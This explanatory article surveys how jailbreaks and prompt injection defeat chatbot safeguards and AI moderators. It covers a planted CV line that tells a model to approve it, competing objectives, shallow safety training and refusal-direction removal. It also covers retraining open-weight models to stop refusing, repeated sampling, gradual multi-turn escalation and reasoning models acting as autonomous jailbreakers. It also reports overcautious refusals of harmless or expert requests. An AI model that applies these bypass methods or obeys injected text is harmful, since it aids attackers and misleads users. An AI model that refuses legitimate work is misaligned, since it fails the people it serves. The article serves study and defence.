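# How generative AI is manipulated into producing harmful content, and why AI content moderation is exposed

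## What is being manipulated, and what counts as content moderation?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Their developers use training and filters to try to block forbidden kinds of output, but people keep finding ways to get it. People can also mislead the AI systems that social networks use to find posts that break their rules, by wording a post so that the system misjudges it. In both cases, someone shapes the text or pictures a model receives to change what it does. Many newer moderation systems also run on the same kind of language model as chatbots.

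The harmful content covered here is hate and harassment, sexual abuse imagery (including fake nudes of real people), encouragement of suicide or self-harm, and practical help with violence. Each company writes its own rules about such content. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that restrictions vary between models, though the techniques for getting round them are often the same. National laws also differ. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. Even people who apply the same standard disagree. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of mostly implicit toxic statements on which human raters reached only moderate agreement about harm. Whether a moderation system has made an error therefore depends on which rules are applied and who interprets them.

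### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(next token | all tokens so far). The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

The user's message is only part of what the model reads. The developer's instructions, called the system prompt, come before it and might tell the model to act as a bank's assistant and keep answers short. The input also includes the conversation so far, and may include a web page or file that the system has just fetched. The software joins all of this into one sequence.

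Special tags mark where each part begins and whose it is. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tags also set priority: the system prompt outranks the user, and text from a web page should inform the answer but not be treated as instructions. But the tags are in the same stream as all the other text. The model learns in training to give them weight, and no separate mechanism enforces the ranking. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside an LLM there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in LLM applications to this lack of separation.

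The first phase of training, called pre-training, teaches a model to continue text from an enormous scrape of the internet, including abusive text. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. NIST describes the usual next steps, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. Developers first train the model on a much smaller set of high-quality sample answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the LLM so that its answers score well with the reward model.

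Safety training uses these same tools to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and answer acceptable ones. It makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned in pre-training, so attackers can try to bring the suppressed abilities back. Image generators work differently internally, but they also take a written prompt and are usually protected by filters.

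### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is input, usually from the user, that gets a model to produce content it was trained or instructed to withhold. Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The two overlap, and people often use one name for the other.

A translation app can illustrate the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discusses an app that sends the developer's instruction to translate and the user's text to the model as a single string. If the user's text asks for a silly phrase and the model prints it instead of a translation, that is prompt injection, but not a jailbreak, because no rule forbade silly phrases. If a user instead finds a wording that makes an ordinary chatbot swear when its developer trained it not to, the attack is a jailbreak. No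 injection is involved, since a chatbot is supposed to take instructions from its user. An attack is both when text in the translation app asks for a swear word and the model supplies one against its training.

Willison (2024) titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes the test that an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. Ye and colleagues draw the line a little differently, counting a chat jailbreak as injection only when the user's message impersonates something of higher rank, such as the system prompt.

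The injection in the translation app is direct because the attacker is the user. An injection is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, post or file written by someone other than the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs, and an applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The applicant never uses the recruiter's system, and the recruiter, who is the user, gets the bad result. NIST observes that the user is the victim in many indirect attacks.

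### One request through a chatbot's checks

"Content moderation" can mean either controlling a generative model's inputs and outputs or judging what people publish on a platform.

As an example of the first job, suppose a teenager asks a chatbot to write abusive messages about a classmate. Many services run a guard model, a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of the generative model. A guard model that checks inputs can block the request, but it can also miss it if the wording hides the purpose.

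The request then reaches the LLM, where the system prompt and safety training both push towards a refusal. A jailbreak tries to overcome them at this stage. If the chatbot looks something up, the page it fetches is added to the text the model reads, and that page can contain an indirect injection. Whoever wrote the page would then be steering the answer, possibly without the teenager's knowledge. Once the model has drafted an answer, an output guard may check it, but the guard can miss abuse in a form that was rare in its training data. The provider may also keep logs and ban accounts that misuse the service.

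The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers increasingly study and deploy such layers together, and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Layers may protect less than they seem to, partly because they may miss the same requests. If two checks each miss one harmful request in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same ones. NIST warns that guard models may have "correlated failures" with the models they monitor, and that attackers can target the guards directly.

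Much of this protection can be removed from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever runs the model can leave out the guards and train it to stop refusing.

### One post through a platform's checks

Suppose instead that the teenager writes the messages without AI help and posts them on a social network. The relevant system is now an AI moderator, which judges users' posts against a platform's rules. Kath and colleagues divide an AI moderator's lifecycle into four stages: labelling, detection, review and appeals, and auditing.

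The first of these comes before the post exists. A detector learns from examples that people, and increasingly LLMs, have labelled as abusive or acceptable, and flaws in the labels can carry over into the detector. Labelling is hard because the same sentence can be neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice.

When the post goes up, a small, fast classifier typically scores it. Running a large LLM on every post is too slow and expensive for a big platform, so Kath and colleagues describe LLMs as specialists for grey areas such as sarcasm, cultural references and complicated harassment. The platform may give the LLM its written rules to apply, which is called policy-as-prompt. Small changes to a word can make a classifier score a post wrongly. An LLM may understand the altered spelling but still follow an instruction that the author has planted in the post, or accept a misleading account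 of what the post means. Getting a moderator to treat hateful content as harmless is called whitewashing, and getting it to treat harmless content as hateful is called smearing.

Flagged posts may go to a human reviewer. An LLM often drafts the explanation that the user will receive or summarises a long thread for the reviewer, and a slanted summary can mislead a reviewer who never reads the whole thread. The same can happen if the user appeals. In the last stage, auditors check past decisions for bias and deliberately attack the system to find weak points. Some of these auditors are also LLMs, and one that shares the detector's blind spots is unlikely to find them.

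A chatbot has to obey its user most of the time and refuse occasionally, so it must judge every instruction. An AI moderator's rule is simpler because it should never obey anything in a post. That rule is harder to enforce than to state, since an LLM reads the platform's rules and the post in one stream.

### Counting the failures

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. These two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, someone who tries the same request 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the rate per request can still be high when the rate per attempt is low. Ye and colleagues report both the share of 313 harmful requests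 that a model answers, with one message per request, and the share of 100 attempts that make an AI agent leak a file.

The effort behind the attack matters as much as the unit. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes tests in which such attackers beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of those defences.

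A moderation system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless content that the system flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. Most classifiers give a score, and the platform sets the threshold at which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent posts.

Percentages can make a moderation system look better than it is, because most posts are harmless. If 10,000 of a million posts are harmful, a system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will catch 9,000 harmful posts and flag 49,500 harmless ones.

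A model's training affects whether it labels too much or too little content as abusive. Kath and colleagues report research in which two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too little, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much. The researchers attributed the over-labelling to safety training that rewarded caution.

### Where the problem came from

People were publicly manipulating chatbots before today's LLMs existed. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating what users said and then producing racially and politically charged posts of its own. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". By 25 March Microsoft's head of research had apologised, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says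 It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

A year later, researchers showed that a moderation tool could also be fooled. Google and its offshoot Jigsaw had built Perspective, which scores how toxic a comment is, from millions of comments rated by panels of ten people. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine abusive phrases from the tool's demonstration page, where they scored between 79% and 91%. Small changes to the spelling or punctuation left the insults readable but lowered the scores to between 2% and 20%. Perspective also made the opposite error. When the researchers negated the phrases so that they no longer insulted anyone, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

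The test of nine chosen phrases showed that the filter could both miss harmful text and flag harmless text, and that an outsider with no access to the model could find out how it fails. The test cannot show how often the filter fails in use. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found that the tool had not significantly improved since then.

By then, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to help measure the toxicity of their models' output and to clean training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The comment filter's weaknesses could therefore carry over into chatbot testing. The service closes on 31 December 2026.

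The term "prompt injection" appeared in a tweet in May 2022, and Willison proposed it independently that September, after Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it. The name is modeled on SQL injection, an attack in which text that a visitor types into a website is run as a database command. Within days, Twitter users were using prompt injection for fun on a recruitment startup's bot that replied automatically to any mention of remote work, and one user got the bot to threaten the president.

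Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and Willison at first hoped LLM providers would offer a similar separation. In an April 2023 update to his post, he called this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current LLM architecture. David C, writing in December 2025, thought it very possible that nobody would ever fully solve the problem.

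## Why does a model trained to refuse still produce harmful content?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations of how abilities that safety training suppresses can resurface. The most direct evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders cannot examine the internal workings of closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### Competing objectives

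Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. Most requests create no conflict between these goals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that many jailbreaks work by creating such a conflict, which it calls "competing objectives". The attacker adds an innocent-looking instruction to the harmful request, and following that instruction makes it hard for the model to refuse. Any reply then does badly on one of the goals, and sometimes the model gives the harmful reply.

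The conflict is built into the training. Their example is the reinforcement learning step for InstructGPT, which in simplified form maximises

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pre-training text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The distance and fit terms help to keep the model fluent and capable, but they also pull it back towards its behaviour before safety training.

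To test the idea, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of them when they were sent unaltered. An attack that told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase succeeded on seven, but on only two when a neutral greeting replaced the phrase. An attack that banned the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on eight, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. Only the conflicting instruction changed within each pair of attacks, so these comparisons are better evidence for the explanation than any single success rate, although the numbers are small.

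Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the same tests. It also refused a harmless request that used the same role play, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against that style of attack. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tried on Claude worked, so training against a known attack had left the underlying conflict in place.

### Mismatched generalisation

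The other cause that Wei and colleagues proposed is a gap in coverage, which they named mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns languages, codes and formats that its refusal examples never include. When a harmful request arrives in one of these forms, the model may be able to follow it without its refusal training taking effect.

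The clearest example used a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into an unreadable string of characters. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the 32 requests encoded this way, and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoded text.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem, because a larger model trained in the same way has the same conflict between goals and gains new abilities that safety training must then cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a guard model must be able to decode an encoded request to flag it as harmful.

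GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are long out of date, so the success rates measured on them don't describe current models. The two-cause explanation has held up better, although Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly because both models were closed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as a prominent hypothesis about a problem researchers did not sufficiently understand. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, from tests that combined attacks a model could resist individually.

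### Shallow safety training

Neither cause says where in the reply safety training does its work. In many models the answer is the first few tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found when they compared models before and after safety training. At each position in a reply, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token. The researchers measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

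D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens x. The result is zero when the two versions agree completely.

The comparison used harmful answers to 330 requests and small models from the Llama and Gemma families. The versions with and without safety training diverged widely over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the one without safety training would have.

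A second experiment tested the same point on Llama-2-7B without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Pre-training had already taught the model how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve a lot just by making the model start one. The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

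That shortcut leaves safety-trained models vulnerable once a harmful answer has begun. The share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer for the models to continue. A jailbreak that tells the model to open with an agreeable phrase exploits the same weakness through the user's message, so a single attack can exploit both competing objectives and shallow training.

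Ordinary training does little to teach the model anything beyond opening with a refusal. Sample answers written by people rarely begin by helping with a crime and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for replies it produces itself, and once those replies reliably open with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what the model would do after it had started to comply.

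Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave a mathematical reason why safety training has less effect on later tokens. In the simplest form of safety training, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p is 0.05 the loss is about 3, and if p is 0.99 it is about 0.01. Even before safety training, a model can predict the rest of a refusal fairly well from its first words, so it learns little from the later tokens. The proof assumes that these tokens are almost certain, but in two Llama models the measured probabilities rose steeply after the opening to only around one half, so the proof is idealised. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had also traced the problem to token-by-token training, which gives early tokens a stronger learning signal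 because they influence everything after them.

Lyu and colleagues also showed that a short harmful passage placed in the middle of a refusal could turn the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusing, so a longer protected opening would not be enough. This attack requires control over part of the model's reply, which anyone running an open-weight model has but most chatbot users do not. Safety training therefore has to teach a model to recover from harmful text wherever it appears, and training on such interruptions made the tested models more robust.

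A model producing harmful text may already have the information it needs to recover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states partway through harmful replies, after inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The states at those tokens provided a usable signal for distinguishing harmful replies from harmless ones, and the signal became clearer the further the reply had gone.

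In October, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described the safety training of current LLMs as shallow. Its method has the model assess a request before answering, so that training mainly affects the assessment and the decision that follows, rather than the stock refusal phrase. In November, *SAVeR²* (2026) reported that safety training built around a model's reasoning changed its behaviour throughout replies to harmful requests, but changed replies to ordinary requests very little. Shallowness therefore seems to result from common training methods, and deeper training is possible. However, KL divergence only measures how much a model has changed, and attackers can still find ways to bypass safety training that has changed a model substantially.

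### The refusal direction

Inside an LLM, each token becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, that the model updates layer by layer. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless requests, then took the difference between the two averages.

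In all 13 open chat models the researchers studied, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, that one direction strongly affected refusal. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests despite their training, and their other abilities changed little. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

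*Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025 that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This is consistent with the signal *Any-Depth Alignment* found deep inside harmful replies.

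*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, including replies to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions for these categories differed considerably, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

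Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that a model's several refusal directions do not act as backups for one another. Suppressing one was enough to break refusal in each of the four models they checked. Six kinds of jailbreak that appear very different also all weakened the same internal signal, by as much as 83%. This helps explain why so many unrelated tricks work, since a jailbreak can succeed by weakening the one signal on which refusal depends.

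Coalson and Hong then trained models to keep refusing while the known refusal directions were switched off, which forced the models to develop new ones. The average success rate across the six attacks fell to 1.6%, and the models still answered an average of 88.5% of harmless requests. All six attacks were older than the defence, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attack designed for it. The result does suggest that training can reduce reliance on a single signal.

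These experiments all used open models, many of them with fewer than ten billion parameters. The largest closed models may be organised differently.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who is refused can send the same request again and may get an answer, because the software that runs an LLM usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that a model can have a small chance of giving useful instructions even for requests it nearly always refuses. Shallow safety training helps explain this, because it mostly affects the start of a reply, and a few unusual tokens there can take the reply past that point.

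The earlier calculation, with 100 attempts at 1% each, is one case of a general formula. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is again about 63%. With 3,000 attempts it is 95%. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and n, so if a developer cuts p to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That can seriously hinder an attacker who types each prompt by hand, but it matters much less if a script sends them.

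In practice, an attacker can learn from each refusal, which raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and a provider can notice the pattern and close the account. Some requests are also harder than others, so repeated attempts don't help equally with all of them. Suppose half the requests in a test succeed on 0.2% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, only about 43% of the requests will have succeeded, and the total can never exceed 50%.

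Something similar happens with real models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests, using models from the Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama families. For each request taken separately, the results followed the formula. The average over all the requests rose more slowly, roughly as

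−log(average success after k attempts) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants for the model. This kind of relationship is called a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the slower growth by a small number of requests with extremely low chances of success, which hold out long after the rest have given way. Llama 3 8B was the exception that supports the explanation. Every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, and its average rose faster than a power law.

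Attack success rises in a regular pattern with repeated attempts, so developers can estimate the risk from many attempts without making them all. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled how the difficulty of requests varies and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from data on 100. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore rank attacks, and perhaps models, in the wrong order.

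The exact form of the growth is still in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent b changes as attempts accumulate, so the curve is not an exact power law. In Biroli's model b rises, so a forecast that keeps it fixed would be too low for a very persistent attacker. The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly varied the request by adding noise to the model's internal version of it, which a chatbot user cannot do. A smaller test with altered characters gave the same general pattern.

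Even if no single user keeps trying, the chance of a harmful answer grows as more people send requests. If each request has its own probability pᵢ of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then receive billions a day, so failures too rare to appear in testing will appear in use. Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. They considered only attackers who do not adapt, so an attacker who does could succeed more often than the forecasts imply.

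### Why open-weight models are harder to protect

The provider of a closed model keeps it on its own computers, where it can screen requests, fix weaknesses and block people who misuse it. A downloaded model has no such filters, and its developer cannot revoke access, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, updated in October 2026, connects these risks with China's embrace of open-weight models, which researchers say is narrowing the country's gap with the United States.

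A small amount of retraining can undo a model's safety training. When Qi and colleagues retrained a safety-trained Llama-2 model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates and to 87.9% after six. The early updates changed the first few tokens of the reply most, where the effects of safety training were concentrated. Earlier research they cite found that retraining on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so a business that adapts a model for its own use may damage the safeguards by accident.

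Suppressing the refusal direction does not require retraining the model. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and to 79.9% without it. The system prompt still reduced harmful answers, but the person running the model decides whether to include it.

This kind of tampering used to take time and expertise. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it became much more accessible and popular within a few months. Many people do not need to do it themselves, because others share the modified models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly tuned to lack safeguards.

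Developers have tried to make safety training harder to remove, so far with limited success. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely fail. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that the researchers, working with the non-profit FAR.AI, could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21. Casper estimates that current techniques withstand a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at best.

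Casper estimates that leaving dangerous material out of the training data improves resistance about tenfold. An attacker has less to recover from a model that never learned the material. This should work better for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, than for harassment, which takes little more than ordinary language skills.

A developer can also try to judge in advance how much harm an altered model could do. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it made a malicious version under controlled conditions and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions with refusals removed have appeared since. According to the article, such a comparison is weak because the models available for comparison keep changing, and nobody outside OpenAI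 oversaw it. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

People can run open models privately, adapt them and often pay less for them, and supporters see them as a protection against a few companies controlling the technology. Most of the research on refusal described above also depended on open models. But they trail the best closed models by only a few months. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Rambhatla, who directs the laboratory behind the 21-model test, warns that the consequences of removing open models' safety features grow as the models become more powerful.

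## How often do jailbreaks succeed on current systems?

A persistent user can still get harmful content out of the leading chatbots. US government investigators did so in 2026 with all four chatbots they tested. Published success rates for jailbreaks range from below 3% to above 97%, sometimes within a single study. The rate depends on who attacks, how many times they try, whether filters protect the model, and what the researchers count as a success.

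### Five families of jailbreak

Jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses. False framing claims an innocent purpose for a harmful request, such as research or fiction. Developers train models to help people, and a model cannot reliably check who is asking or why.

In gradual escalation, a user starts with harmless messages and spreads the request over the conversation, going a little further each time. Filters that check each message separately can miss the escalation, and the model's earlier answers make the next one look like a natural continuation.

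Attackers can disguise a request by putting it into a code, a less common language or a programming task. This exploits the gap in safety training that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation.

Automated search uses software to generate many versions of a prompt, test them and build on the ones that come closest to succeeding. It exploits the small chance that a model will answer a request it usually refuses.

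In a more recent family of jailbreaks, the attacker gives an LLM a goal, and that LLM plans the persuasion and holds the conversation with the target model by itself. It relies heavily on false framing and gradual escalation, but a person no longer needs the skill or patience to carry them out.

### The US government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested the finished products that the public uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, investigators chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test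 despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they tested each platform once.

In less than 12 hours, every platform produced a plan that GAO judged viable. The safeguards responded each time by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators always got around them with what GAO calls common techniques.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The plans still contained mistakes, such as misplaced roads in one case and an obstructed view in another, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

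FedScoop reports that GAO and one of the companies discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company's representatives said that a third had received benign answers, a third had been refused, and the model had redirected the remaining third towards something less harmful. By that count almost no single reply was harmful, yet the investigators still obtained the plan they were after. They may have assembled it from answers that each looked acceptable on their own. If so, checking each message separately would have caught little.

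The tests show that such a failure is possible on each platform, but four tests are too few to estimate how often it happens. Even if a determined tester succeeded only half the time, all four tests would succeed about one time in 16. GAO also withheld which platform produced which result, so nobody can use the published findings to rank the four.

All four companies said their products had become safer since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic gave the fullest reply, in a letter that Mascaro quotes. The company did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also objected to the comparison between models and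 said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail.

These replies don't show how much the chatbots added to what a search engine would have provided. GAO says that the information "wasn't new", and that the platforms contributed by combining it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". But GAO mentions no comparison group in its summary of its method, so "weeks or months" looks like an estimate. Measuring the difference would require two similar groups of people to attempt the same task, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

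People have already used chatbots to prepare real attacks. ASIS, an association for security professionals, reports that the man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion of January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police, and that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto before a school attack that May. It also cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which most of the chatbots tested gave guidance on weapons, tactics and choosing targets. According to ABC News, one AI company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases do not show how often safeguards fail, because nobody outside the companies can count the requests that chatbots refused.

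### Five turns to information on biological weapons

GAO's testers had hours and could send hundreds of prompts, but researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did this by steering gradually towards information about biological weapons. The success rate reached 88%, and no model resisted completely.

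The 88% is the highest rate Cisco found, so it is a poor guide to the average. Every answer that meets the researchers' criterion also counts equally toward a success rate, although information about biological weapons ranges from textbook facts to practical help. The result still matters because a test that sends only one message per request would miss this kind of attack.

Tightening the safeguards can block legitimate users. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A model can refuse a disease expert who asks directly and answer an attacker who approaches the subject gradually, because it has access only to their words, not their purpose.

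### Reasoning models as attackers

Cisco's method required someone to steer a conversation. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether an AI could do this instead. They used four reasoning models (LLMs built to work through a problem in several steps before answering): DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received general instructions and a harmful goal, then talked to a target model for ten turns without further human help.

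The study, published in *Nature Communications*, tested nine target models with 70 harmful requests in seven areas, including cybercrime, poison and self-harm. Three LLM judges scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

The headline success rate was 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the maximum score. It is not the share of conversations that succeeded, or the success rate against any one target. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximum-score reply to 2.86% of the requests (two out of 70), compared with 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34.29% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

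The attackers' success rates varied almost as widely. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43%, but Qwen3 on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally stopped once the target started giving harmful answers, because its own safety training took effect, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

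Two control experiments support the claim that the attacks succeeded because of the planned conversation. When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, even the weakest target, DeepSeek-V3, gave maximum-score replies to only 4.28% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a sample of the requests, only four of 900 replies reached the maximum score.

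Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that as models become better at reasoning, they also become better at undermining the safety training of other models, a trend the researchers call "alignment regression". The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence that the attack works, because they tested only one attacker without reasoning abilities, and one of their four reasoning models mostly failed. Attackers also do not always need to be powerful. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to cover more recent work, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that, after specialised training, could jailbreak much larger models.

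The targets' results also suggest that a model's resistance depends on more than its age. Llama 3.1 70B came out before Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it gave maximum-score replies to fewer than half as many requests. All nine targets are now behind the leading models, so their individual rates are historical. The finding that a person can delegate the whole attack to an ordinary model will probably stay relevant longer, because delegation lowers the skill and time an attack requires.

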